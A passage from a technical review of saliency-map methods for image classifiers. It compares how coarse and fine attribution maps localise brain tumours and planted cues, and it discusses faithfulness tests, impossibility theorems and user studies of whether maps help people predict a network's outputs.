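| Bottom right | 3, 1 | 1, −2 | 3.75 | 1 | 0 |

The average gradients are 1.25 and 0, so Grad-CAM puts its peak at the bottom right, where the first feature is largest. The strongest pattern in the matrix is the pair of gradients at the top left. The squared gradients sum to 25, and this pair accounts for 20 of that. Keeping only this pattern puts the peak in the correct cell but erases the small contribution at the bottom right.

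Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that keeping the strongest pattern approximates the gradient matrix at least as well as Grad-CAM's averages do. HiResCAM does better by the same measure because it keeps the whole matrix. On the tumour scans, the three patterns they kept contain only about half of the squared gradient in the 8 by 8 layer and a third in the finer layer. The researchers acknowledge that keeping only these patterns makes the map more concentrated but less accurate about small changes in the score.

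The last step, fusion, scales the maps from two layers to the same range, stretches them to the image size and averages them. For the tumour scans, it gives equal weight to a map of 8 by 8 cells and one of 30 by 30.

### Counting the cells

The rule for choosing layers is simple. If an object fills a fraction $\rho$ of the image, and layer $l$ has $H_l$ by $W_l$ cells, then the object occupies about

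$$n_l = \rho\,H_l W_l$$

cells. For a pituitary tumour, this gives 0.0141 · 64 = 0.90 cells in the coarse layer and 0.0141 · 900 = 12.7 in the finer one.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested the rule on BRISC, a dataset of 6,000 contrast-enhanced MRI slices (Fateh, Rezvani and colleagues, 2026). A radiologist and a physician supervised the outlining of the tumours. The classifier, an EfficientNet-B1, was right on 97.9% of the test slices. The table gives pointing-game scores for the 859 test slices with tumours.

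| | Glioma | Meningioma | Pituitary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the image (%) | 3.86 | 4.66 | 1.41 |
| Cells in the 8 by 8 grid | 2.47 | 2.98 | 0.90 |
| Cells in the 30 by 30 grid | 34.7 | 41.9 | 12.7 |
| Grad-CAM (%) | 9.4 | 46.9 | 1.3 |
| HiResCAM (%) | 12.2 | 55.7 | 5.7 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, 8 by 8 only (%) | 14.6 | 53.4 | 7.3 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, both layers (%) | 23.6 | 75.1 | 27.7 |

For pituitary tumours, adding the finer layer almost quadrupled the score, to 27.7%. That is much better than a point chosen at random, which would hit 1.4% of the time, but the peak still misses nearly three tumours in four.

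Pituitary tumours are not hard to see. Fateh and colleagues trained twelve segmentation networks on the tumour outlines, and all of them matched pituitary tumours better than the other two types. These networks label every pixel, so the size of the grid cells limits them much less. This makes it more plausible that the coarse grid caused the single-layer maps' poor scores.

Averaging maps from two layers is not enough to produce the gain. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues fused maps from a related method with one weight per channel, the overall pointing-game score fell from 20.5% to 18.7%. With separate weights for each cell, fusion raised it from 25.8% to 43.3%. They did not fuse HiResCAM maps, which would have shown whether the SVD is needed. The haemorrhage study suggests that HiResCAM can also benefit from an earlier layer.

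### Where the gain ends

If the coarse grid is the problem, finer cells should help less as objects grow. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested this on 1,401 photographs from Pascal VOC, using grids of 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 cells. Fusion raised the pointing-game score by 21.4 points for objects smaller than 5% of the image, but by only 1.0 point for those larger than 35%. The tumour scans fit the same trend, despite being a different kind of image and using a different network. The average tumour fills 3.3% of the image, and the gain was 17.5 points.

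They predicted that a second layer would become useful when an object covers fewer than about four cells. A bilinearly stretched map peaks at the centre of a cell, so whatever the weights are, the peak can miss an object that lies between two centres. They therefore require an object to span two cells in each direction. The geometry alone justifies a lower threshold, because any span one cell long already contains a centre. They describe the prediction as a geometric argument, not a theorem.

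In the VOC results, fusion scored better on the pointing game at every object size. Two other measures were the share of the map's total value inside the marked box and the overlap between the box and the bright part of the map. Fusion lowered both on the full set but raised them for small objects. The effect reversed when the average object occupied between 3.3 and 4.5 grid cells.

In the tumour scans, fusion slightly raised the average share inside the outline for tumours below 5% of the image, which occupy 1.2 cells on average. Over all tumours, which occupy 2.1 cells on average, it slightly lowered that share. The switch from gain to loss therefore came between one and two cells, about half the predicted four or less. The general relationship with size is well supported, but the four-cell figure is only a rough guide.

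### What a better localisation score leaves open

The researchers chose the layers, their weights and the rank by testing combinations on training images and keeping the one with the best localisation scores. This is a fair way to build a tool for finding tumours, but it is circular as evidence of faithfulness, because it selects maps that match the tumour outlines whether or not the classifier relies on the pixels inside the outlines.

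The evaluation images are also not fully independent of the training images. BRISC has no patient identifiers, and Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026, *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*) found many training slices that closely resemble test slices. In their experiment, including such slices raised a network's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. This overlap could make the classifier and the chosen settings look better than they are, but it is unlikely to explain the gain from fusion, since fusion gives a similar gain on small objects in VOC.

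Localisation measures can also rank maps differently. The objects in the VOC test fill 44% of the image on average, so a diffuse map covers more of the box than a compact one. Grad-CAM++ scored 42.8% on overlap and the fused map 26.1%, even though the fused map did better in the pointing game. For objects below 10% of the image, the fused map had the best overlap when the cut-off for bright areas was half the map's maximum. With a cut-off of 70%, LayerCAM led by 32.7% to 20.8%.

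LayerCAM's results on the tumour scans are a clearer warning against judging a map by its pointing-game score alone. LayerCAM scored 30.7%, the best of the existing methods. But when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the classifier's final part, the network could no longer tell the tumour types apart, and LayerCAM's map still had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original. For HiResCAM, the correlation was 0.27.

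The likely cause is that LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero, a step that also makes guided backpropagation insensitive to the weights. With random final weights, about half of the channels get positive gradients. LayerCAM adds up those channels and ignores the rest, so its map stays bright wherever many features are active. In HiResCAM, positive and negative contributions can cancel, and the pattern changes with the weights. Contrast agent makes many tumours stand out in these scans, so a map of general activity may highlight them without showing how the classifier uses them.

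For a fair comparison, the researchers computed LayerCAM at the coarse last layer, although its designers intended it to include earlier ones. The result is therefore better grounds for distrusting the pointing game than for judging LayerCAM as designed. A useful control would be to play the pointing game with maps from the randomised network. If those maps found almost as many tumours, we could infer little about the trained classifier from the score.

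The fused map did slightly better in this test, with a correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.31 for the single-layer map. If the finer layer had contributed a fixed picture of the scan's edges, the fused map should have changed less than the single-layer map. This is modest evidence that the added detail depends on the classifier. When the researchers randomised deeper into the network, the results varied too much between random draws to show any effect of fusion.

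### Why did deletion get worse?

The deletion and insertion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, and the finer map gave mixed results on them. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used 180 images from each dataset. PCG-CAM, one of the existing methods in the table, finds a dominant pattern in the gradients but reduces it to one weight per channel.

| Map | Tumours, deletion | Tumours, insertion | VOC, deletion | VOC, insertion |
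|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, both layers | 0.510 | 0.847 | 0.349 | 0.848 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, last layer only | 0.453 | 0.845 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| HiResCAM | 0.442 | 0.840 | 0.341 | 0.854 |
| PCG-CAM | 0.505 | 0.793 | 0.399 | 0.793 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.515 | 0.766 | 0.372 | 0.821 |

On the tumour scans, adding the finer layer clearly worsened the deletion score and barely changed the insertion score. On VOC, it improved both scores slightly, but HiResCAM's coarse map had the best scores.

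The researchers think the deletion score is poor because, with a finely structured map, the test removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid patch. They add that deletion is least trustworthy on medical scans because altered brain tissue looks unlike anything the network has seen.

The first part of this explanation fits the other evidence poorly. PCG-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use only the coarse 8 by 8 grid, and their deletion scores are about as bad as the fused map's. Finer structure also doesn't have to hurt, since Poly-CAM refines its maps almost to single pixels and its deletion scores on ImageNet improved. The removed pixels are also unlikely to be very scattered, because each cell of the 30 by 30 grid is 8 pixels wide and bilinear stretching makes the map smooth. However, scattering could matter more on the tumour scans than on VOC, because the finer layer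 has half the weight on the scans but only a third on VOC.

The second part is plausible, since the choice of fill had a large effect in the breast MRI study. But the network also receives partly altered scans in the insertion test. If unfamiliar tissue makes the deletion result unreliable, it also weakens the insertion result, which the researchers rely on as evidence that their map is faithful.

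A simpler possibility is that the finer layer improves the peak of the map but worsens the ranking of the other pixels. Finding a tiny tumour precisely has little effect on the deletion area. Suppose hiding a pituitary tumour lowers the network's confidence by 0.5. Hiding pixels in the order ranked by a perfect map would cover the tumour within the first 1.4% of pixels, while a coarse map might need 6%, or about four cells. The perfect map would therefore reduce the deletion area by about 0.046 · 0.5 = 0.023. The fused map's deletion area is 0.057 larger than the single-layer map's, so a poorer ranking of the remaining pixels could easily outweigh the better peak.

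Two measurements would help to decide between these explanations. The first is the fall in confidence after removing only the first 1% or 2% of pixels, where a better peak should show up. The second is the deletion score when both maps remove square blocks of the same size. If the gap disappeared, the arrangement of the removed pixels would be the likely cause. If it remained, the finer layer would probably be ranking less important tissue too high.

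### Gliomas and the limits of an outline

Gliomas and meningiomas occupy similar numbers of cells, so cell size can't explain why the fused map's peak fell inside the outline for only 23.6% of gliomas, compared with 75.1% of meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects what the classifier uses. A meningioma usually has a sharp margin and a fairly uniform appearance, so most of the evidence for it should lie inside its outline. A glioma grows into the surrounding tissue, which often swells. The classifier may recognise it partly from this swelling (oedema) or from how the tumour displaces the brain around it.

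In that case, a faithful map would score badly. If the classifier takes 30% of its evidence from inside the outline and 70% from the swelling around it, a perfectly faithful map would place only 30% of its total value inside the outline, and its peak might lie outside.

BRISC has a single outline for each tumour, so it can't separate the tumour from the swelling around it. The 2020 BraTS challenge, which *Advancing Precision* describes in a review of tumour datasets, labelled the two separately for gliomas. With labels like these, one could measure how much of a map falls on each region.

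The glioma scores may also be low because the tumour outlines are less certain. All twelve segmentation networks that Fateh and colleagues trained did worst on gliomas, though the differences were much smaller than in the pointing game. Another possibility is that the maps are poor for this class.

An X-ray example shows the conflict between faithfulness and localisation more plainly. Englebert and colleagues describe a network that was trained to recognise abnormal bones but appeared to rely mostly on plaster casts. It labelled one X-ray abnormal although the image showed a cast and no fracture. A coarse CAM was enough to reveal this because a cast is large. On another X-ray, the CAM covered a wide area around a fracture, while Poly-CAM marked the broken edge of the bone and a loose fragment. Finer cells help when the evidence is small, but whatever its size, a score against the fracture's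 outline would measure only whether the network used the same evidence as a doctor.

Researchers could test the suggestion for gliomas by hiding the tumour in one copy of a scan and an equal area of the surrounding swelling in another, then comparing how far the glioma score falls. As a control, they would also hide the same shapes elsewhere in the brain. If hiding the swelling lowered the score more, that would mean the model relies more on the swelling than on the tumour, and the maps that missed the tumour's outline would be correct.

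## Networks trained to rely on a known cue

A saliency map that misses a glioma is wrong only if the classifier uses the glioma, and nobody knows in advance what a network trained on ordinary scans uses. Experimenters can get around this by building a dataset with a planted cue that predicts the label. They train a network on it, change the cue to confirm that the network relies on it, and then check whether a saliency map marks the cue. This comes closer than removal or randomisation tests to comparing a map with a right answer, provided they have ruled out other things the network could be using.

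### A digit and a decoy

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two vertically stacked blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other is a decoy, a square with diagonal lines that looks the same for both labels. The digit is equally likely to be on top or at the bottom.

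A ResNet-18 and a fully connected network both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting every pixel of the decoy to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so a good map should mark the digit and not the decoy. Plain gradient maps marked both, as did integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image) and occlusion (which covers small patches in turn and records how the score changes). In some images, LRP marked only the decoy.

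Shah and colleagues attribute this to "feature leakage", in which a map also marks places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit on top, the gradient maps marked only the digit.

A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Suppose an image consists of ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, either 1 or −1, and the other nine numbers are 0. A network can solve this task by adding up the first five numbers. If the third number is 1, the score is 1, and all the evidence is in the third position. But the gradient is the same at all five positions, because raising any of those numbers would raise the score by the same amount. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have gradients of this kind when it separates the labels by the largest possible margin.

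The gradient therefore correctly gives the effect of a small change, but it doesn't show which position determined the score for this image. Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve this problem in the example, because the other positions contain zeros, but not in BlockMNIST, where the decoy contains bright lines.

The study doesn't compare fine maps with coarse ones, because all these maps have a value for every pixel and it didn't include Grad-CAM. But a correct map with only two cells could have identified the right block, and the pixel-level maps did not. Changing the network helped more. When Shah and colleagues trained networks on images altered slightly to mislead them (adversarial training), the gradient maps marked only the digit.

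The occlusion result raises a doubt about the design. Occlusion measures actual changes in the score, so the score must have changed when a patch covered part of the decoy. Blanking the whole decoy rarely changed the predicted label, but the score can change even when the label stays the same.

### A hospital tag

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control, a network that does not rely on the cue. They used X-rays of hands sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. For the hands, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They trained other networks on images with vertical stripes or a blurred background instead.

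A network's reliance score was the fraction of images that switched to the chosen class when the cue was added, out of those the network didn't originally assign to that class. A network counted as reliant if it scored above 0.85, and as a control if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then used the similarity index SSIM to compare each map with a reference map that marks only the cue. The table shows the results for the tag.

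| Images | Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation produces sharp outlines and matches the reference best, but its maps also match well in the control, where the network ignores the tag. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the network that ignored it than in the one that relied on it. A bright tag on one of these maps is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. SSIM may exaggerate the problem, because the reference is blank almost everywhere, which raises the score of any mostly dark map.

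Guided backpropagation still distinguished the two kinds of network about as well as the other methods, or better. Its score fell by 0.20 for the hands and 0.07 for the dogs when the network ignored the tag. The plain gradient's score fell by 0.09 for the hands and rose by 0.05 for the dogs. This agrees with Yona and Greenfeld's finding that guided maps depend partly on what a network has learned.

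Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On untagged hand X-rays, the guided maps of the reliant and control networks had a similarity of 0.75, so the fault would be hard to see. The other methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their maps did differ between the two networks. But a user normally has only one network and can't tell from an unusual map that a hospital tag is the cause. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure this ability and argues that some explanations may be effective.

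All four methods work at the level of pixels, so this study doesn't compare resolutions either. The segmentation algorithms the researchers ran isolated the tag in only 25% of the tagged images. Newer networks such as SAM may do better, but an image-guided upsampler that follows visible regions could still merge a planted cue with its surroundings.

### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) compared coarse and fine methods on the same networks. They rendered 50 species of artificial birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They removed a part by rendering the same scene without it, which left no hole or blurred patch.

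They also removed random parts from half of the training images so that the network would be familiar with incomplete birds. If several species matched the remaining parts, they treated all of them as equally correct. With all five parts removed, a network identified the species no better than chance, so the background didn't reveal the species.

They scored each method on three qualities. Completeness measures whether the map marks the parts that the network needs and leaves out the others. Contrastivity measures whether the map moves to different parts when one asks about a different species. Correctness compares the map's total over each part with the fall in the class score when that part disappears:

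$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the two for image $n$, and $N$ is the number of images. A map unrelated to the true effects scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The overall score is the average of the three qualities.

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
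| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| VGG16 | Gradient times input | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
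| ViT-B/16 | Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 | Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Integrated gradients, a pixel-level method, was more complete than Grad-CAM on every network. Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse maps miss parts because the parts are small. The gap is largest for ResNet-50, whose last grid has a quarter as many cells as those of the other two networks. This is consistent with their explanation, but the networks also differ in many other ways.

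The finer map had no consistent advantage in ranking the parts by importance. Grad-CAM had the better correctness score on VGG16 and ViT-B/16, while integrated gradients had the better score on ResNet-50. Retraining the networks changed the correctness of integrated gradients by between 0.015 and 0.031, so its lead of 0.04 on ResNet-50 is only slightly more than the largest of these changes. Grad-CAM's lead of 0.08 on VGG16 is more convincing. Gradient times input also has a value for every pixel, yet it had the lowest overall score on all three networks.

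On ViT-B/16, a version of LRP designed for transformers scored 0.86 overall and beat integrated gradients on all three qualities, although it gives only one value per patch. Grad-CAM did badly on the same network because its contrastivity was no better than chance. Its coarse grid can't be the main reason, because the LRP method used an equally coarse one.

BagNet had the highest overall score, 0.90. It computes features from image patches of 33 by 33 pixels and applies a linear classifier to each. No cell can contain information from the other side of the picture, so a statement about a cell is much closer to a statement about the pixels beneath it. This is an argument for changing the network instead of sharpening its maps afterwards.

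The scores are a poor measure of fine detail because they sum the map's values over a whole part. For example, moving a bright spot from the tip of the beak to its base would not change them.

### Every method at the same layer

Comparing Grad-CAM with a pixel-level gradient changes both the method and the layer being explained. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last few steps of the computation, starting from features that already represent large patterns. A pixel-level method traces the score back through the whole network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) separated the effects of method and layer in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* by applying every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

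The test images were two-by-two grids of photographs, and the network had classified each photograph with at least 99% confidence when shown it alone. The score is the share of a map's positive values that falls on the photograph of the class in question. A uniform map would score 25%.

If a grid contains two breeds of dog, the network may really use one dog as evidence for the other, and this score would wrongly treat that evidence as an error. Rao and colleagues therefore also built a version in which each photograph has its own classifier, which the other three photographs can't influence. Any value on those three is then an error. To try to induce such errors, they put the same class in two opposite corners.

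Much of the apparent difference between the methods came from the layer at which they were applied. At the input, all the gradient-based methods did poorly on the ordinary grid, with positive values almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM also did very badly at the input, where its maps highlighted edges across all four photographs. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM.

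The disconnected version reversed part of the ranking. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, because averaging the gradients removes the information about which one is connected. Gradient-based methods and LayerCAM were nearly perfect at every layer, and scored slightly lower at the later layers only because bilinear upsampling spread their values across the borders.

Rao and colleagues then blurred the fine maps, which improved localisation. On a VGG11, integrated gradients computed at the input and blurred with a 257-pixel window localised better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring also made the two methods agree more on which images were easy or hard to localise. With a 129-pixel window, the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80.

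A small example shows how blurring can help. Suppose four pixels in the correct photograph have values of 5, −4, 3 and −2, and four in another have 4, −5, 2 and −3. The positive values sum to 8 and 6, so the correct photograph has only 57% of the positive total. Averaging each set of four gives 0.5 and −0.5, so the correct photograph then has 100%. In these networks, gradient times input sums to the class score, apart from constant terms, so the sum over a region is more meaningful than the values of its individual pixels.

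But the benefit depends on the network. Blurring hardly helped gradient times input on a ResNet-18. The researchers attribute this to batch normalisation, which recentres the features around zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. A VGG11 with batch normalisation behaved like the ResNet.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extends the comparison to seven networks and finds one method, a version of LRP, that localises well at every layer. This is the best result for a fine map in the grid test, but the score counts only positive values, and this version of LRP favours positive contributions. Its performance also varied greatly with the settings. LRP's failures on BlockMNIST and in randomisation tests are further reasons for caution.

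The more recent *Playing the network backward* (2026) also puts methods on the same grid, averaging every map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels before playing the pointing game. This narrows the differences between the leading methods. The test uses objects that people have marked, so it measures localisation, not whether a map finds a known cue.

Rao and colleagues point out that their test can't measure a map's accuracy within a single photograph, because nobody knows which parts of it the network uses. The test therefore shows only whether a map highlights the right quarter of the image, not whether its finer detail is accurate.

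### When the planted answer is wrong

A network may not use a planted cue as its designers intended. When Shah and colleagues trained networks with the digit always on top and then moved it to the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance. The networks had learned the digit's position as part of the cue.

A high reliance score for the hospital tag shows that adding the tag changes the prediction, but the network may also use the bones. On a tagged X-ray of a young child, the tag and the bones support the same answer. If the network uses both, a reference map that marks only the tag is wrong, and the test penalises a map for correctly marking the bones. Researchers could check by removing the tag from some copies of the X-ray, hiding the bones in others and comparing how far the network's score for that answer falls.

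In FunnyBirds, several sets of parts may each be enough to identify a species. One component of the completeness score gives an explanation full credit for marking any sufficient set, even if the network relied on another. The correctness score avoids this by measuring the effect of removing each part, but only one at a time. If either the beak or the tail is enough, removing one may barely change the network's score for the species, and both would look unimportant.

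Some cues have no useful location. For hand X-rays with a blurred background, the similarity between the maps and the reference was 0.13 to 0.21, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag. The reference marks the blurred area, but blur is a lack of detail across many pixels, so no single pixel shows it. With a colour cast over the whole image, even a perfect map would be nearly uniform. More cells wouldn't help in either case. Adding or removing the blur and recording how the prediction changes would show the reliance directly.

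Digits, pasted tags and cartoon birds are also much simpler than real photographs, so results on them may not carry over. Hesse and colleagues tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, and their results barely changed, but they still recommend testing on natural images too. Shah and colleagues tested on photographs by retraining networks with only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels kept. On two sets of photographs, with fewer than 40% of the pixels left, ResNets did better with the pixels the gradient had ranked lowest than with those it had ranked highest. This suggests that the gradient's failure isn't limited to toy data, although retraining has the problems that arose in the ROAR test.

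A failure on simple data is more informative than a success. If a method can't distinguish a digit from a decoy, there is little reason to trust it on a street scene, but a method that passes this test may still fail on the street scene.

### What an attribution can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete, in a different sense from the FunnyBirds completeness score, if its values add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever a network only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the value it would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, another widely used method.

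In this example, a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 and a baseline of 0, and the network adds a function of this pixel to whatever it computes from the other pixels. The table gives three such functions. Each is linear between the points shown, and its last segment continues past 0.5.

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 0.25 | Value at 0.5 | Attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
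| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Score rises |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Score falls |

The two properties require the attribution to be 1 in all three cases, because it depends only on the difference between the endpoints. A pixel can therefore be bright on the map whether a small change to it would raise the network's output, lower it or leave it the same.

The general theorem concerns a user who must decide between two such behaviours from the attribution map alone. Someone who ignores the map and answers "yes" 30% of the time will be right in 30% of the cases where the behaviour is present and 70% of those where it is absent, for a total of 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the map can guarantee a better total across all the networks the theorem covers. The theorem requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes in question, and the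 class of networks to be rich enough to include functions like those in the table, as ReLU networks usually are.

The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to explain. Planted cues test trained networks, so a good score doesn't contradict the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee a good result on the next network either. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, in experiments on eight datasets that include images.

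The argument works for pixels as well as for patches, so a finer grid doesn't avoid the problem. The problem doesn't arise if the network is linear, because when the score is a weighted sum of the features, an attribution does determine how the score responds to them. This is why the theorem doesn't conflict with HiResCAM's guarantee about cells.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature of interest many times and recording the model's output. Adebayo and colleagues used the same approach when they added the tag to check whether a network relied on it. But researchers have to know what to change, and a map can still help them find candidates.

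*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Its examples are decision trees and a type of linear regression, but neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated. If two equally good networks rely on different pixels along the same edge, a faithful ranking must differ between them. This would affect a pixel-level map more than one that adds up whole patches.

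### Two marks in one cell

The claim about resolution needs a cue that a coarse map can't place. An eye and a beak may share a cell in FunnyBirds, but its scores combine all five parts. A more direct design would put two marks inside one cell and make only one of them predict the label. For a ResNet-50 with cells 32 pixels wide, it could work as follows:

1. Use every photograph with both labels, so that the photographs themselves predict nothing.
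2. Choose a 32-pixel block at random and draw a ring and a square in it, each 8 pixels wide, with their centres 16 pixels apart. Each mark has a gap at the top or bottom. Swap their positions at random.
3. Train one network on images where the ring's gap determines the label and the square's gap is random. Train another with the roles reversed.
4. Check the reliance. Flipping the gap in the informative mark should reverse the prediction, and flipping the other gap or erasing that mark should leave the score almost unchanged.
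5. Compute maps of both networks for the same test images, add up the values over each mark, and count how often the informative mark gets the higher total. Guessing would score 50%.

Using two networks controls for detail that comes from the photograph. Suppose an upsampler sets its weights from the photograph alone and gives the coarse cell a weight of 0.8 at the ring and 0.6 at the square, with the rest going to the neighbouring cells. If the cell has a CAM value of 6 and its neighbours have 1, the ring gets 0.8·6 + 0.2·1 = 5 and the square gets 0.6·6 + 0.4·1 = 4. The weights are the same for both networks, so if their coarse values are similar, the ring scores higher in both maps. The method then identifies the correct cue for only one of the two networks, which is 50% accuracy, however sharp the maps' edges are.

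Such an upsampler could do better if the neighbouring cells differed. Receptive fields overlap, so the cell to the left may respond more strongly to the left-hand mark. A bilinear map can also reflect that difference, so it is the right baseline. FeatUp's implicit variant has a better chance of beating it, because shifting the image by a few pixels can move the two marks into different cells. HiResCAM at an earlier layer might also succeed, since the marks would lie in separate cells there.

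Researchers could then vary the distance between the marks and find the smallest distance at which a method picks the informative mark in, say, 90% of images. This would measure how precisely a map can locate the network's evidence, and that precision may be much lower than the map's number of cells suggests. A method that succeeds with drawn marks might still fail on photographs, where evidence rarely has such clear boundaries. But if an upsampler picks the informative mark only 50% of the time until the marks are a full cell apart, its finer detail doesn't show which mark the network used.

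## Whether maps help people predict what a network will do

A map that marks the right cue is still of no use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people judged from saliency maps which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

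Researchers have used two kinds of task to test whether maps are useful. In a prediction task, people study a network's outputs and maps, then predict its output on new images. In a checking task, they see an output and decide whether it is correct. A faithful map should help people predict outputs, because these depend only on the network. It may not help them check outputs, because whether an output is correct depends on what is in the image, regardless of what the network relied on.

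### Learning to predict a network

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online for a prediction task and kept about 240 for each of three networks after screening. Each participant studied five images labeled by the network, and most also saw a map for each image. Participants then predicted the network's label for seven new images. They went through this cycle three times.

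The test images came without maps. If maps had been included, a method that coloured them red for one class and blue for the other would have got a perfect score without people learning how the network works.

The usefulness score compares people who trained with maps to people who trained without them:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{average accuracy after training with maps}}{\text{average accuracy after training without maps}}$$

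One network told huskies from wolves by the background. People who had seen its Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the labels correctly in the three sessions, an average of 82.5%. People who had seen no maps averaged 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's score is 82.5/61.6 = 1.34.

The second network sorted leaves from two plant families that differ in details such as veins and margins, not in overall shape. The third was an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the network's labels were wrong, so people could not do well just by recognising the animal. One group saw a control map that marks whatever stands out to the eye, without using the network.

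| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no map. Grad-CAM's coarse maps helped most when the cue was a large area of snow or grass. For the leaves, only methods that give a value for every pixel were significantly better than no map. These results are consistent with people needing finer maps for smaller cues.

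However, the evidence from the leaves is weak. People who had trained with plain gradient maps averaged 84.8%, compared with 82.6% for Grad-CAM. The significance tests compare each method only with no map, and the methods differ in much more than resolution.

None of the maps helped with the foxes. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues had found a similar result with LRP maps in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Their participants learned some of the features that a network responds to, but the maps helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

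### Where the network looked and what it found there

Colin and colleagues considered three reasons why the maps might have failed for the foxes. One was that the maps were unfaithful, but their deletion scores were no worse than in the other two experiments. Another was that the maps were too complicated to understand. The researchers measured each map's complexity by its size as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies, but complexity didn't explain the failure for the foxes.

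The third idea was that the two classes look alike in the places the maps highlight. A map may show that a network relies on a fox's ears without showing whether it responds to their length, shape or colour. To test this, the researchers compared the highlighted regions of the two classes in each pair, using a measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. The more alike the regions were, the less useful the maps were, and for the foxes every method highlighted regions that were very similar across the two classes. This fits the idea, but the comparison covers only three pairs of classes, and the pairs also differ in other ways.

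A finer map would have the same limit if it only outlined the ear more precisely. It could help if the network relied on a smaller part, such as the tip, because marking that part alone would rule out other possibilities. It still wouldn't show whether the tip's colour or shape mattered.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tried to supply the missing information by breaking features down into concepts. Their method cuts images into crops, runs the network on each crop and collects the features in a matrix $A$, with one row for each crop. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to $A$:

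$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

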